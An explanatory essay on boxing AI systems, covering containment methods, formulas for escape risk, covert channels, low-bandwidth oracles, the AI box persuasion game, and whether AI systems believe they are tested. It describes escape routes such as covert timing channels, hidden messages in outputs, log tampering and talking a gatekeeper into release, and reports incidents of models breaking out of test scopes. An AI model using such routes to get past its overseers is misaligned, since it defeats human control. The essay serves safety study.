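# Judging the security of a boxed AI system: how hard escape is, and what the system believes

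## What is a boxed AI system, and what extra security can a box give?

A boxed AI system is one whose operators keep it from affecting the world except through channels they allow. Researchers proposed the idea mainly for future systems that might be both very capable and badly motivated, so that people could test or use them before having good reason to trust them.

A boxed AI system might be a question-answering system that runs on one computer in a locked room, with no network connection. An operator types a question, the system prints an answer, and as far as anyone knows nothing else passes between the computer and the outside world. If the system is still there after a year, it may have looked for a way out and found none, or it may never have tried, either because leaving would serve none of its goals or because it expected to fail. The operator can't tell these cases apart by watching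 the system. If a technician then left a network cable plugged in, a system that had found no way out or had expected to fail would leave once it noticed the cable, while a system with no reason to leave would go on answering questions.

The box is the set of physical and software limits around the system, and a barrier is any one of those limits, such as the missing network connection. The printed answers are a permitted channel, a route by which the operators mean the system to affect people. The system escapes if it gains influence outside the box by a route the operators did not allow. Copying itself to another machine would be an escape. Talking the operator into plugging in the network cable would also be an escape, because the cable is not a permitted channel, even though the system used one to persuade the operator. A misleading printed answer that costs a reader money is not an escape,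 though it may do as much damage.

The system in the locked room is also an oracle, which *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines as an AI that acts only by answering questions. Many boxed systems are not oracles. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a very clever person, whose only objective is a high score at Super Mario Brothers. Such a system might escape in order to get more points, without wanting freedom. Human players have already exploited bugs in the game to run their own code, which is enough to set the score to the largest number its field can hold, 2³¹ − 1. A capable system would find those bugs too. If the software around the game accepted larger numbers, the system might then look for flaws in the emulator and end up running code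 on the host server, where it could discover the internet.

The example also shows how hard it is to know where a box ends. Unplugging the network closes one route out, but Babcock and colleagues list others that a designer could easily miss: radio interference from the hardware, deleted files that are still on a disk, and data that survives from one test to the next.

### Three kinds of control

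Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the methods for keeping an oracle safe into three groups. Capability control limits what the system can do or learn. Motivational control shapes its goals. Checks and balances are meant to catch dangerous behaviour early enough for the operators to shut the system down.

The most literal kind of box is physical capability control. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong suggests keeping the system in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals), giving it no robot arms or other moving parts, and, if necessary, housing it in a concrete bunker packed with explosives that a gatekeeper can set off. He prefers crude precautions to clever ones because a very intelligent system might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall without limbs.

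Capability control also includes what these papers call "epistemic" control, which covers the information going into and out of the system. Limiting output gives the system less room to manipulate its readers, and wiping its memory after each run prevents some long-term plans from forming. Limiting input is meant to keep the system ignorant, but Armstrong expects least from this measure because every question carries information about the people who ask it. A superintelligent system would extract more of that information than its operators could, and they could not find out how much they had given away.

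It is hard to know whether motivational control has worked. Operators can train a system by feedback, which may teach it concepts that nobody could have written down, but they cannot be sure that it has learned the concept they intended. An explicit utility function, a formula that scores outcomes for the system to maximise, is easier to check but much harder to write. Armstrong still sees more room for progress in motivational control than in physical confinement, which people already understand fairly well. He adds that a complete solution would remove the need to restrict the system to answering questions.

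Checks on a boxed system depend on it not knowing when it is being tested. Armstrong recommends that operators verify a random sample of answers, chosen only after the system has answered, since a system that could recognise a test question might answer it differently. He has less faith in honey pots, which are temptations placed where the system is forbidden to go, because they may expose a young system but a superintelligent one would recognise the trap.

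Caskey, Williams and colleagues (2021) take a stronger view of the importance of monitoring in *Logical Foundations for Protecting Materials and Facilities from those with Malicious Intent*, a paper on physical security from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They hold that a barrier without detection is only a deterrent. One of their cases is a Brazilian bank robbery in which thieves spent months digging a tunnel under a city street and took nearly $70 million from the vault. Given enough time, a thief can get through any wall that nobody is watching, and there is no obvious reason to expect a boxed AI system to give up sooner.

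This scheme has no separate group for the system's beliefs. Operators shape those beliefs by controlling information, which seems to be a form of capability control, but a belief changes behaviour only in combination with a goal. A burglar who learns of a night guard stays away because he does not want to go to prison; the same news would not deter someone who wanted to get caught. Checks work partly in this way too. Armstrong points out that the risk of getting caught would itself push an oracle towards better behaviour. This works only if the oracle believes in the risk. Beliefs can also make a system harder to contain. Babcock and colleagues expect that a system which knows or guesses that there is a world outside its test environment will probably want to influence that world.

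Later authors have drawn these distinctions differently. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom counted incentives and tripwires (hidden tests that trigger a shutdown) as capability control, along with boxing. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, he also included the case of an AI that behaves well because it suspects that it is in a simulation. A commenter on the guide suggested an arguably cleaner division into three methods: changing an agent's goal, changing how it works out what will achieve the goal, and changing the world so that different actions achieve it. Beliefs then fall under the second method and walls under the third. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* uses just two categories, an AI's motivations and the options open to it. This is close to the contrast between a system that does not try to leave and one that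 cannot, although an option that the system has not noticed does not fit neatly into either category.

### Measuring what the box adds

The extra security a box gives is the expected harm from running a system without the box, minus the expected harm from running it inside the box. Expected harm is the sum of the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability.

This way of valuing protection comes from ordinary information security. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) describes a firm with data to protect. If an attack occurs with probability *t*, succeeds with probability *v*, and costs the firm λ when it succeeds, the expected loss is *v* × *t* × λ. If security spending lowers the probability of success from *v* to *S*, the benefit is (*v* − *S*) × *t* × λ. Caskey and colleagues use a formula of the same form for nuclear sites, in which risk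 is the probability of attack × (1 − the effectiveness of the protection) × the consequence. Both formulas have separate factors for the attacker's intent and the strength of the barrier.

A box needs more terms than a vault does, because people have to use what is inside it and they make mistakes. The expected harm that remains with the box in place is

$$H_{\text{box}} = a \, s \, D + u \, D_u + C$$

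where *a* is the chance that the system attempts to escape, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the harm from a successful escape. The chance that the operators let the system out by mistake is *u*, and *D*ᵤ is the harm that follows. *C* is the expected harm through permitted channels.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the system would turn against its operators if it could, doing 100 units of harm. Suppose also that its answers do 1 unit of expected harm wherever it runs. In the box, one escape attempt in twenty succeeds, and there is a 1% chance that a technician accidentally connects the machine to a network.

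| | Deliberate harm or escape | Operator error | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No box | 10 | – | 1 | 11 |
| Box | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Box with *s* ten times lower | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.15 |
| Original box, system half as likely to turn | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.3 |

The box gives 9.4 units of extra security. Making it ten times harder to escape adds only 0.45, because most of the remaining harm comes from the system's answers. The better-behaved system in the last row is safer in the original box than its predecessor was (1.3 against 1.6), yet the box provides only half as much extra security, 4.7 units, because this system would also do less harm outside it. Low extra security can therefore mean a poor box or a harmless system, and an operator cannot tell which from the figure alone.

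Difficulty of escape is a measure of *s*. In *Advancing Nuclear Security*, Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025) propose that US nuclear regulators rate a plant's protection in roughly this way, by the probability that its defences detect, delay and stop an attacker in time. They tried the method in simulation on the Monticello plant. The score assumes one standard adversary, the "design basis threat", whose numbers and characteristics the regulator specifies. Scoring a box would likewise require specifying how capable the system is, how much time it has and how many attempts it gets.

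The factor *a* depends on what the system wants and believes, and it is much harder to estimate. According to slides from INCOSE, a professional society of systems engineers, the likelihood of an attack is highly uncertain and changes rapidly because it depends on the attacker's capability, motivation, intent and other opportunities. The slides suggest looking instead at the criteria an adversary would use to choose among attacks. For an AI system, that would mean asking what it believes about its situation.

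Neither measure deals properly with operator error. Babcock and colleagues warn that developers may create unintended connections to get around a technical problem, and even a box that resists every attack from within can have this weakness. The system's motives do matter once the mistake has happened, because *D*ᵤ depends on what the system does with its new access.

Permitted channels are even harder to close, because a useful box has to let something out. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, whose data are perfectly confidential but useless to everyone. *s* has no bearing on the effects of the answers once they leave the box. Good motives in the system would rule out deliberate manipulation, but the system could still make honest errors, and its owners could still put correct answers to bad use. Good motives also wouldn't remove a danger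 Armstrong raises, that society could come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to turn it off.

The formula has two weaknesses. First, Gordon and Loeb hold the threat fixed while the firm improves its defences, which they present as a simplification. Caskey and colleagues start from the opposite principle, that attackers change their intent as opportunities and obstacles appear. If a boxed system knows anything about its barriers, *a* may change whenever the operators change *s*. Second, Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model because, they argue, nobody treats a small chance of ruin as equivalent to its average loss. The harms that led people to propose boxing are often catastrophic, and for such harms a difference in expected harm probably understates how much a cautious person would value a good box.

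### Why box a system that might talk its way out?

Armstrong compares boxing with solitary confinement, which controls a person by cutting off contact with the outside world. The comparison holds only in part, because an oracle exists to send messages to people, and Armstrong regards manipulating those people as its fastest way to gain power. He therefore accepts that no superintelligent system is safe merely because it is boxed.

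He still recommends the box because he thinks imperfect precautions are useful. A well-designed physical box would leave social engineering, the manipulation of people, as the only way out, whereas a system with access to factories would have countless others. Operators can also add other kinds of control, such as checks and motivational methods, to a system that is already confined.

Armstrong's remaining argument is that a safe oracle must be far easier to specify than a safe AI that acts on its own. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an AI that acted on its own, but all of them could accept the same description of a safe oracle, one that stays in its box and answers accurately. That seems right about the specification, but it is less clear that the oracle is easier to build. Armstrong himself shows that "stay in the box" takes a lot of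 work to define, because the definition has to let waste heat leave but not a laser beam, and has to count a copy of the program running elsewhere as the system.

Others defend boxing as a temporary measure. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) describes it as a tool for testing and developing systems with more robust safety properties, and rejects it as a long-term solution. The reading-group guide to Bostrom's book raises the worry behind this rejection, that controlling one AI only helps until somebody less careful builds an uncontrolled one. Babcock and colleagues also point out a problem with using a box for testing. Developers learn what a system can do and what its goals are mainly by testing it, so they have to choose a box for the first tests before they know how strong it needs to be.

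## How can the difficulty of escape be measured, and what does it leave out?

Computer scientists were working on how to confine untrusted programs long before there were AI systems that seemed worth boxing. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else. The customer wants the program to process the data and return a result without passing anything to its owner. If the program does the work badly, the customer has the wrong results as evidence and can ask for compensation, but a leak usually leaves no trace. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he wanted a solution that would work for any program, including one written to leak data.

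Some leaks go through storage: the program writes a file and its owner reads it later. Others go through what Lampson called legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services. The owner has to see the bill, and its amount can encode a few bits of the customer's data (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Covert channels are the hardest to block because nobody designed them to carry information. For instance, a program can vary how heavily it uses the computer, and another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed. The signal may be faint and noisy, but as long as there is some effect, a suitable code will get a message through reliably, though slowly.

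Lampson's simplest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. He rejected it as impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. Some trustworthy software therefore has to block every channel. Lampson thought the number of channels was surprisingly large but finite, and he doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. The same doubt applies to any measurement of how hard a box is to escape, because it can only cover the channels that somebody has thought of.

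Lampson proposed that the customer dictate what goes into known channels. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system would hold the program to a fixed pattern of activity, slowing it down if necessary. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that operators could close storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty. Lampson had already suggested a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. Confinement then becomes a matter of degree, measured by leakage in bits per second.

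In one respect, a boxed AI system is easier to confine than Lampson's program, which has an accomplice outside who knows the code and watches for the signal. A change in a computer's workload is no use to an AI system unless a person or machine notices it and acts on it. But Lampson could assume it was safe to give the customer the output, whereas the customer is the person most exposed to a capable AI system.

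### Rating a barrier against an attacker

Any rating of a barrier has to assume a particular attacker, because a garden fence that will hold a toddler all afternoon will hold a teenager for only a few seconds.

Security engineers build this into their ratings. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, evaluators give an attack points for each thing it demands of the attacker. A product does well if even the easiest known attack on it scores many points. Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, list these ranges:

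| What the attack demands | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 (under a week) | 19 (over six months) |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (multiple experts) |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 (public) | 11 (critical) |
| Window of opportunity | 0 (unlimited) | 10 (difficult) |

For physical devices with tamper-resistant enclosures, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency ENISA, also counts the attacker's equipment and access to sample devices. For smartcards, evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of carrying it out. That separation would be useful for AI systems, because many copies of a system can use an attack that one copy has found. The GlobalPlatform slides describe the scaling of attacks as catastrophic and say that current methods barely account for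 attacks made up of several parts.

The scale suits human attackers, but most of it fits a boxed AI system poorly. Its top score for expertise goes to a group of human experts. Six months counts as a very long time, but a system that works much faster than a person could fit years of human effort into a week. A boxed system also has constant access to its own barriers, while a thief has to get hold of a smartcard before attacking it.

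Knowledge of the target is the one factor that gives operators an unusual advantage. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* points out that researchers control everything a contained system learns from, so hiding the details of the box is more practical than secrecy usually is in computer security. This advantage shrinks if developers have trained the system on much of the internet, including software manuals.

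The number of attempts can matter more than any of these factors. If a system can keep trying to escape, with the same independent chance *p* of success each time, its chance of getting out at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one attempt in twenty succeeds (*p* = 0.05), as in the invented example earlier, that chance passes one half at the fourteenth attempt and reaches 99% by the ninetieth.

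An alarm changes the result completely. If the operators catch each failed attempt with probability *q*, and then shut the system down for good, a system that never gives up escapes with probability

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

This is about 9.5% with *q* = 0.5 and about 34% with *q* = 0.1. With no alarm it is 100%, however small *p* is. This arithmetic underlies Caskey and colleagues' view that a barrier without detection is only a deterrent.

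Real attempts are not independent, because a system that learns from its failures has a better chance each time, and one that cannot find any flaw gains nothing by trying again. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which the UK AI Security Institute set AI models against deliberately weakened software barriers. Success generally rose with the computing budget, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, got past every barrier in the set at least once.

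Security also depends on how hard escape is compared with the other ways the system could reach its goal. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) applies this to tests in which an AI agent has to find flaws in a piece of software, and concludes that the test environment must be more secure than the software. Otherwise, breaking out may be the easier way to get a good score. A box that is strong enough when a system has an easy task may therefore be too weak when the same system has a hard one.

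### What a container has to do

A rating of this kind measures how well a box holds. Developers who want to test an unfamiliar system need more from a box than that. Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container:

- Developers should be able to see everything the system interacts with, and the container should prevent any other input or output.
- The system should have no control over log files or debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects it sees the computation that actually took place.
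- Automatic checks should shut the system down if it behaves wrongly, and the system should be unable to remove these checks or study them in detail.
- Running the system again on the same inputs should give the same result.
- After a test, developers should be able to return the hardware to its original state.
- Experiments that share hardware should have no way to signal to one another.

Lampson's problem covers the leaks in this list. Much of the rest concerns whether developers can believe what they see, which an air gap (the physical absence of any network connection) does not help with. Without leaving its box, a system could tamper with the records of its own tests to mislead people about what it is like, and they might then let it out themselves.

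In 2016 no available software met all six requirements. The next year, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* reported that every major product it had examined for isolating software had critical flaws discovered in the previous two years. New flaws were appearing fast enough to suggest that many more remained. The paper proposes using several layers of protection (defence in depth), so that a flaw in one does not open the whole box. If a system has a 5% chance of passing each of three layers, and the layers fail independently, it has a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing all three. But layers that rely on the same software may share a flaw, so the paper recommends using a different mechanism for each.

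Containment also burdens developers, and Babcock and colleagues grade it by how much. Light containment is about as much trouble as adopting a new software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the system or the work on it, and heavy containment severely limits what the system can be used for. The *Guidelines* expects heavy containment to be out of the question in a competitive race, because any developer who used it would fall behind. If that is right, leading developers are least likely to use the strongest boxes.

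This record of flaws supports Armstrong's preference for crude barriers over clever ones. A software filter responds to signals, and each signal it accepts gives the system a possible way to exploit a flaw in it. A wall doesn't process signals. It is also easier to check, because an inspector can look for holes in it, whereas a sizeable program has too many possible states for anyone to examine them all.

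The argument is limited because detection helps only if something responds to it. Without the alarm in the calculation above, the wall eventually fails. Babcock and colleagues would ideally put the detectors in the outer layers, so that the system would have to break through something else before reaching them. That seems a sensible compromise, although the detectors are also software and may have flaws.

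### Counting the messages

With an information barrier, operators can count exactly what gets through. Suppose an oracle answers 20 questions and has to choose "yes", "no" or "don't know" for each. The number of different messages it can send in one session is

$$3^{20} = 3{,}486{,}784{,}401$$

or about 3.5 billion. Measured in bits, that is 20 × log₂ 3 ≈ 31.7, slightly less than it takes to store four characters of ordinary text.

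This limit holds however intelligent the system is. A superintelligence might pick the best of the 3.5 billion messages, but it could not send any other. Nobody can be this definite about a software barrier, because its strength depends on undiscovered flaws.

The count is only right if it includes every channel. If the oracle may also leave a question blank, each answer has four options and the total rises to 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion messages, or 40 bits. If instead it always answers but can choose among four recognisable delays, each answer has 3 × 4 = 12 versions, and the session can carry about 71.7 bits, more than twice the original figure. The delay is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described, and the operators can block it with his remedy, by releasing every answer on a fixed schedule.

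The total also grows with each session. One session a day for a year comes to about 11,600 bits, or 1,450 characters, which is enough for a short letter. The system could write one only if it remembered earlier sessions or could work out what it would have said in them. Wiping its memory between sessions makes this harder.

When there are very few possible messages, operators can examine every one in advance. With a single yes-or-no question, they can decide beforehand what they would do after each answer. A person could also read all 32 messages that five bits allow, but not 3.5 billion.

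### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, turn this idea into a design they call the low-bandwidth oracle. They assume the worst case, in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent, gets the highest possible reward for escaping, and could produce at least one output that would eventually lead to its release. Given a free choice, it would pick that output. The operators therefore restrict it to a list of answers that includes no such output. To allow more general answers, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only messages shorter than that.

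In one of their examples, the list contains the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle picks the one whose shares it expects to do best over the coming week. At the end of the week it receives the reward

$$R = \frac{N - r}{N - 1}$$

where *N* is the number of companies and *r* is the rank that its choice achieved. The best company earns a reward of 1 and the worst earns 0.

The reward has to be episodic, meaning that the system cares only about the reward for its next answer. If it cared about later rewards too, it could spread a dangerous message over many answers, each harmless by itself. Two oracles could also split a dangerous message between them. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second.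 This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can only check the two halves together, each oracle has a reason to supply half of a dangerous message that frees them both.

This is about as pure a barrier as anyone has proposed, and it still depends on what the system wants. Operators can confirm the limit on bits by looking at the channel. They can't confirm in the same way that the system cares only about its next reward. (The other design in the paper, the counterfactual oracle, relies much more openly on motives, because the system earns nothing from answers that people read.)

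A limit on bits rules out anything that takes many words to convey, such as a long argument, a large program or the plans for a machine, but it does much less to prevent harm from a short answer. If the oracle names a company, investors may buy its shares and make the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely, because the oracle then decides the outcome instead of predicting it. They recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it.

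Some answers are also hard to judge afterwards. If the operators ask which research project to fund, and then fund it, they have nothing to compare it with. The paper suggests also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. That gives the oracle a reason to choose well, but it doesn't protect the operators from the results of whatever they funded.

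The weakest part of the design is probably the estimate of the shortest dangerous message. Nobody knows how long that message is, and its length depends on the reader as much as on the system. A general who has an army ready and asks whether to attack has already supplied almost the whole message, so the oracle needs to add only one bit.

### Persuading the operator

The measures so far describe equipment and channels. The person who can open the box is also part of its security, but no comparable scale exists for rating people.

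In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, tested the belief that nobody could talk a determined person into letting an AI out of its box. He played the AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. They had to talk for at least two hours. Yudkowsky offered to pay the gatekeeper $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for holding out, but both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

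Under the rules Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game, the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including sheer stubbornness, but has to keep talking. The player in the AI's role may not offer real money or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. Neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent.

Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he expected readers to decide that they would never have fallen for that argument, and to go on thinking themselves immune. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from finding out what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether some training would have protected them. The sample is also tiny. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample of people, three wins in five games would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 23% and 88%. They were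 actually volunteers with an interest in the subject. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

Other players have since written about their games. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports two wins and proposes changes to the rules. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is by a player who lost. These accounts add little evidence, because people are more likely to write about a game that surprised them.

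The game also differs from a real box, in some ways that would make escape harder and others that would make it easier. A real gatekeeper could walk away from the keyboard, ask a colleague or share the decision with a committee. Yudkowsky suggested using a committee in future games but left that for others to try. A real system could offer things of actual value, use trickery or look for a less careful employee. One can reasonably conclude from the games that being sure one would never open the box is poor protection, but they give no usable estimate of how often a trained team would fail.

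Larger experiments have compared language models with human persuaders. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes a study that paid people to answer quiz questions correctly and paid human persuaders to steer them towards particular answers, some true and some false. Models of the Claude 3.5 generation, which newer models have long since overtaken, were more persuasive than the humans. Changing someone's mind about a quiz question is much easier than getting a guard to break a rule, but the result suggests that a boxed system would not need superhuman general intelligence to argue better than most people.

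Babcock and colleagues would respond by barring two-way conversation with any untrusted system above some level of intelligence, and by handling even its log files with great care above a higher level. The *Guidelines* adds that only a few people need to deal with the system directly, so developers can screen and train them, though these people may face extremely clever trickery. Limiting the number of bits the system can send helps more against such trickery than making the box harder to break would, because the oracle with 20 three-way answers has no room to make an argument.

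### What a strong box still lets through

The surest defence against persuasion would be to let nothing out, but that would make the system as useless as Gordon and Loeb's buried computer. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same point about a plan to develop advanced AI inside a leakproof simulated world. People must at least observe the system to get anything from it, and observing it lets out information that affects the real world. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that could communicate with people would get out if it wanted to, but he still favoured virtual worlds for earlier, less capable systems because he expected them to give some protection.

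Operators can always make escape harder by making a system less useful, so a claim that a box is very hard to escape means little without a description of what the system can still do for people.

The difficulty of escape leaves out harm done through permitted answers. Such harm is also hard to spot, because an answer may contain more than its readers notice. Babcock and colleagues mention a system that hides messages in the images it produces. A filter on the output might catch some of this, but it would have to understand the content, and Armstrong distrusts clever barriers of that kind.

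A rating applies to the box as designed, so it doesn't account for mistakes in setting it up. "User error can negate most defenses", according to a caption in the *Guidelines*, and the paper describes several ways this could happen besides the improvised workarounds mentioned earlier. Developers may start ignoring an automatic check that has raised too many false alarms. Somebody without technical training may plug in a device without realising what it connects. An employee might even release the system on purpose, for ideological reasons.

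Errors like these can matter more than all the safeguards the designers built. The three independent layers together give a system a 1 in 8,000 chance of getting through. If there is also a 1% chance that someone has accidentally left a way round all of them, a system that tries to escape has just over a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding. Adding a fourth layer would make almost no difference, but halving the chance of a mistake would nearly halve the chance of escape. AI companies learned from misconfigured tests in 2026 that such mistakes are a real possibility.

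Operators can reduce this gap by testing the box they have built. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* recommends continuous monitoring and repeated tests of the barriers against the agents they are meant to contain. As with other security testing, an open path remains dangerous if no tester looks for it.

### Does computability theory rule out a secure box?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) proves that no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether running the program would harm humans. This result seems to make all these measurements pointless.

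The proof builds on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and no algorithm can tell which will happen for every program *T* and input *I*. Now suppose that somebody had a perfect harm-checker, an algorithm that always gives the right answer about harm in a finite time. They could use it to solve the halting problem as follows:

1. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
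2. This new program harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and otherwise never reaches the harmful step.
3. Ask the harm-checker about the new program. Its answer also reveals whether *T* halts on *I*.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm humans and allows it to act otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any program. A perfect harm-checker would then have to decide, for every program *T* and input *I*, whether *T* halts on *I*. No algorithm can do this, so they conclude that containment in this sense is impossible.

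The theorem is correct, but it covers arbitrary programs, and an operator deals with one particular system. A question that no algorithm can answer for all programs may be easy to answer for a given one. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but accepts that people can verify and completely control a simple noughts-and-crosses program.

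Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, about 40 programs of one small size were still unresolved, even though they were far simpler than any AI system. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every program of that size with a computer-checked proof, but the general problem remains unsolvable.

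The definition of containment is also stricter than necessary for a box, because it requires the control strategy to allow everything harmless as well as stop everything harmful. An operator can accept blocking some harmless programs. The theorem does not rule out stopping every program after an hour, though this will interrupt some that were about to do useful work. A checker that refuses whatever it cannot verify is also possible, although it might refuse most of what people would like to run.

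More importantly, the proof requires a program that can do harm after *T* has finished. The paper explicitly assumes that the superintelligent program's language includes an operation that harms humans. A box is meant to remove that operation. If operators examine 32 possible messages and let out only one, they need to know that the limit works and that any of the 32 would be acceptable, not what the system will compute. A general harm-checker would not help them establish either.

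Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted kinds of software, such as train scheduling, by proving that a program has some desired property. They do not think this can help with superintelligence, because people would want such a system to work on problems like epidemics and climate change, with powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. That is a good argument against verifying the system itself, but how strongly it applies to a box depends on how wide the permitted channels are. If people carry out long, complicated plans that the system wrote, they give it back the power to cause harm, and somebody has to judge the plans.

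Yampolskiy argues that there is no such thing as partial safety where human survival is at stake, so a box that is very likely to hold would not satisfy him. No difficulty rating could be high enough to meet that standard, but people do not apply it to anything else they run. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a chain of events ending in a nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day. They are unsure whether similar confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, and they say that computability theory cannot settle the question.

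## What does it mean for a system to believe it is boxed?

Whether a system tries to escape depends partly on what it thinks its situation is. The phrase "it believes it is boxed" can refer to at least five different beliefs, and a system can hold one without most of the others. Take an AI agent that fixes bugs in a company's software:

- **A barrier exists.** The agent finds that a firewall blocks its connection to another server. It expects to find a way round, supposes that nobody reads the logs, and thinks that its code will go to real customers.
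- **The barrier cannot be passed.** The agent has tried every connection and given up. It still thinks that nobody is watching and that its work matters.
- **Someone is watching and will respond.** The agent has an open internet connection, but it knows that an engineer reads every command and can stop it.
- **The surroundings are a test and nothing in them is real.** The agent thinks that somebody invented the company and its customers. It sees no barrier and no supervisor, but it expects its final score to influence how developers train the next version.
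- **Its outputs will have no effect.** The company is real, the connection is open and nobody is watching, but the agent thinks that its manager has dropped the project and will delete the code unread.

Believing that a barrier cannot be passed includes believing that it exists. Apart from that, none of these beliefs implies another.

A system that believes it is being tested may also believe that its actions have no real consequences, and the second belief can be false even when the first is true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute gave to Claude Mythos 5, one of the AI company's models. The target network was simulated, but the institute had deliberately left the internet connected. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

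A system may also have beliefs about what a test is for. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, report that agents' performance changed a lot when they were told what an evaluation measured, but not significantly when they were told they were in one. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* describes a similar split in the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its abilities than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries.

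### When the belief is wrong

A system can overestimate or underestimate how secure its box is. The table shows each combination of whether the system believes the barriers hold and whether they actually do, with a mistake an observer could make in each case.

| Case | What the observer sees | Wrong conclusion | What is really going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxed and believes it | In a year it never tries to leave | It has no wish to leave | It expects to fail |
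| Boxed and does not believe it | It tries to email a customer and a barrier stops it | It was trying to escape | It thought that email was part of the job |
| Free but believes it is boxed | It breaks into a real company's server | It set out to attack a real company | It thought that any server it could reach belonged to the exercise |
| Free and knows it | It stays on the operators' machine | The barriers are working | The barriers have failed, and it has its own reasons to stay |

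A system can be free and still believe it is boxed. If it is sure that its box holds, it has a reason to treat everything it can reach as simulated, so evidence of an open connection may not convince it otherwise.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents that may be of this kind. Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Neither the break-ins nor the instructions are enough to establish what the models believed, so it would be a mistake to assume from them that the models knowingly attacked real targets or that the misconfiguration was solely to blame.

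Anthropic could look for other open connections by scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, but beliefs leave no such standard trace. The post *a framework for eval awareness*, on the online forum LessWrong, uses a similar grid to compare what a model thinks with how it behaves, and acknowledges that one can't always tell which row a model is in.

### What would count as a belief?

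Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into an experiment. They asked models 16 different questions about the same unknown fact, such as whether a patient had kidney disease or whether a certain player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. From a model's answers to some of the questions, Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number *z* between 0 and 1, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula was

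$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{1-P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where α and β are fitted separately for each question. They set how strong the belief has to be before the model is likely to say yes, and how sharply its choice changes around that point.

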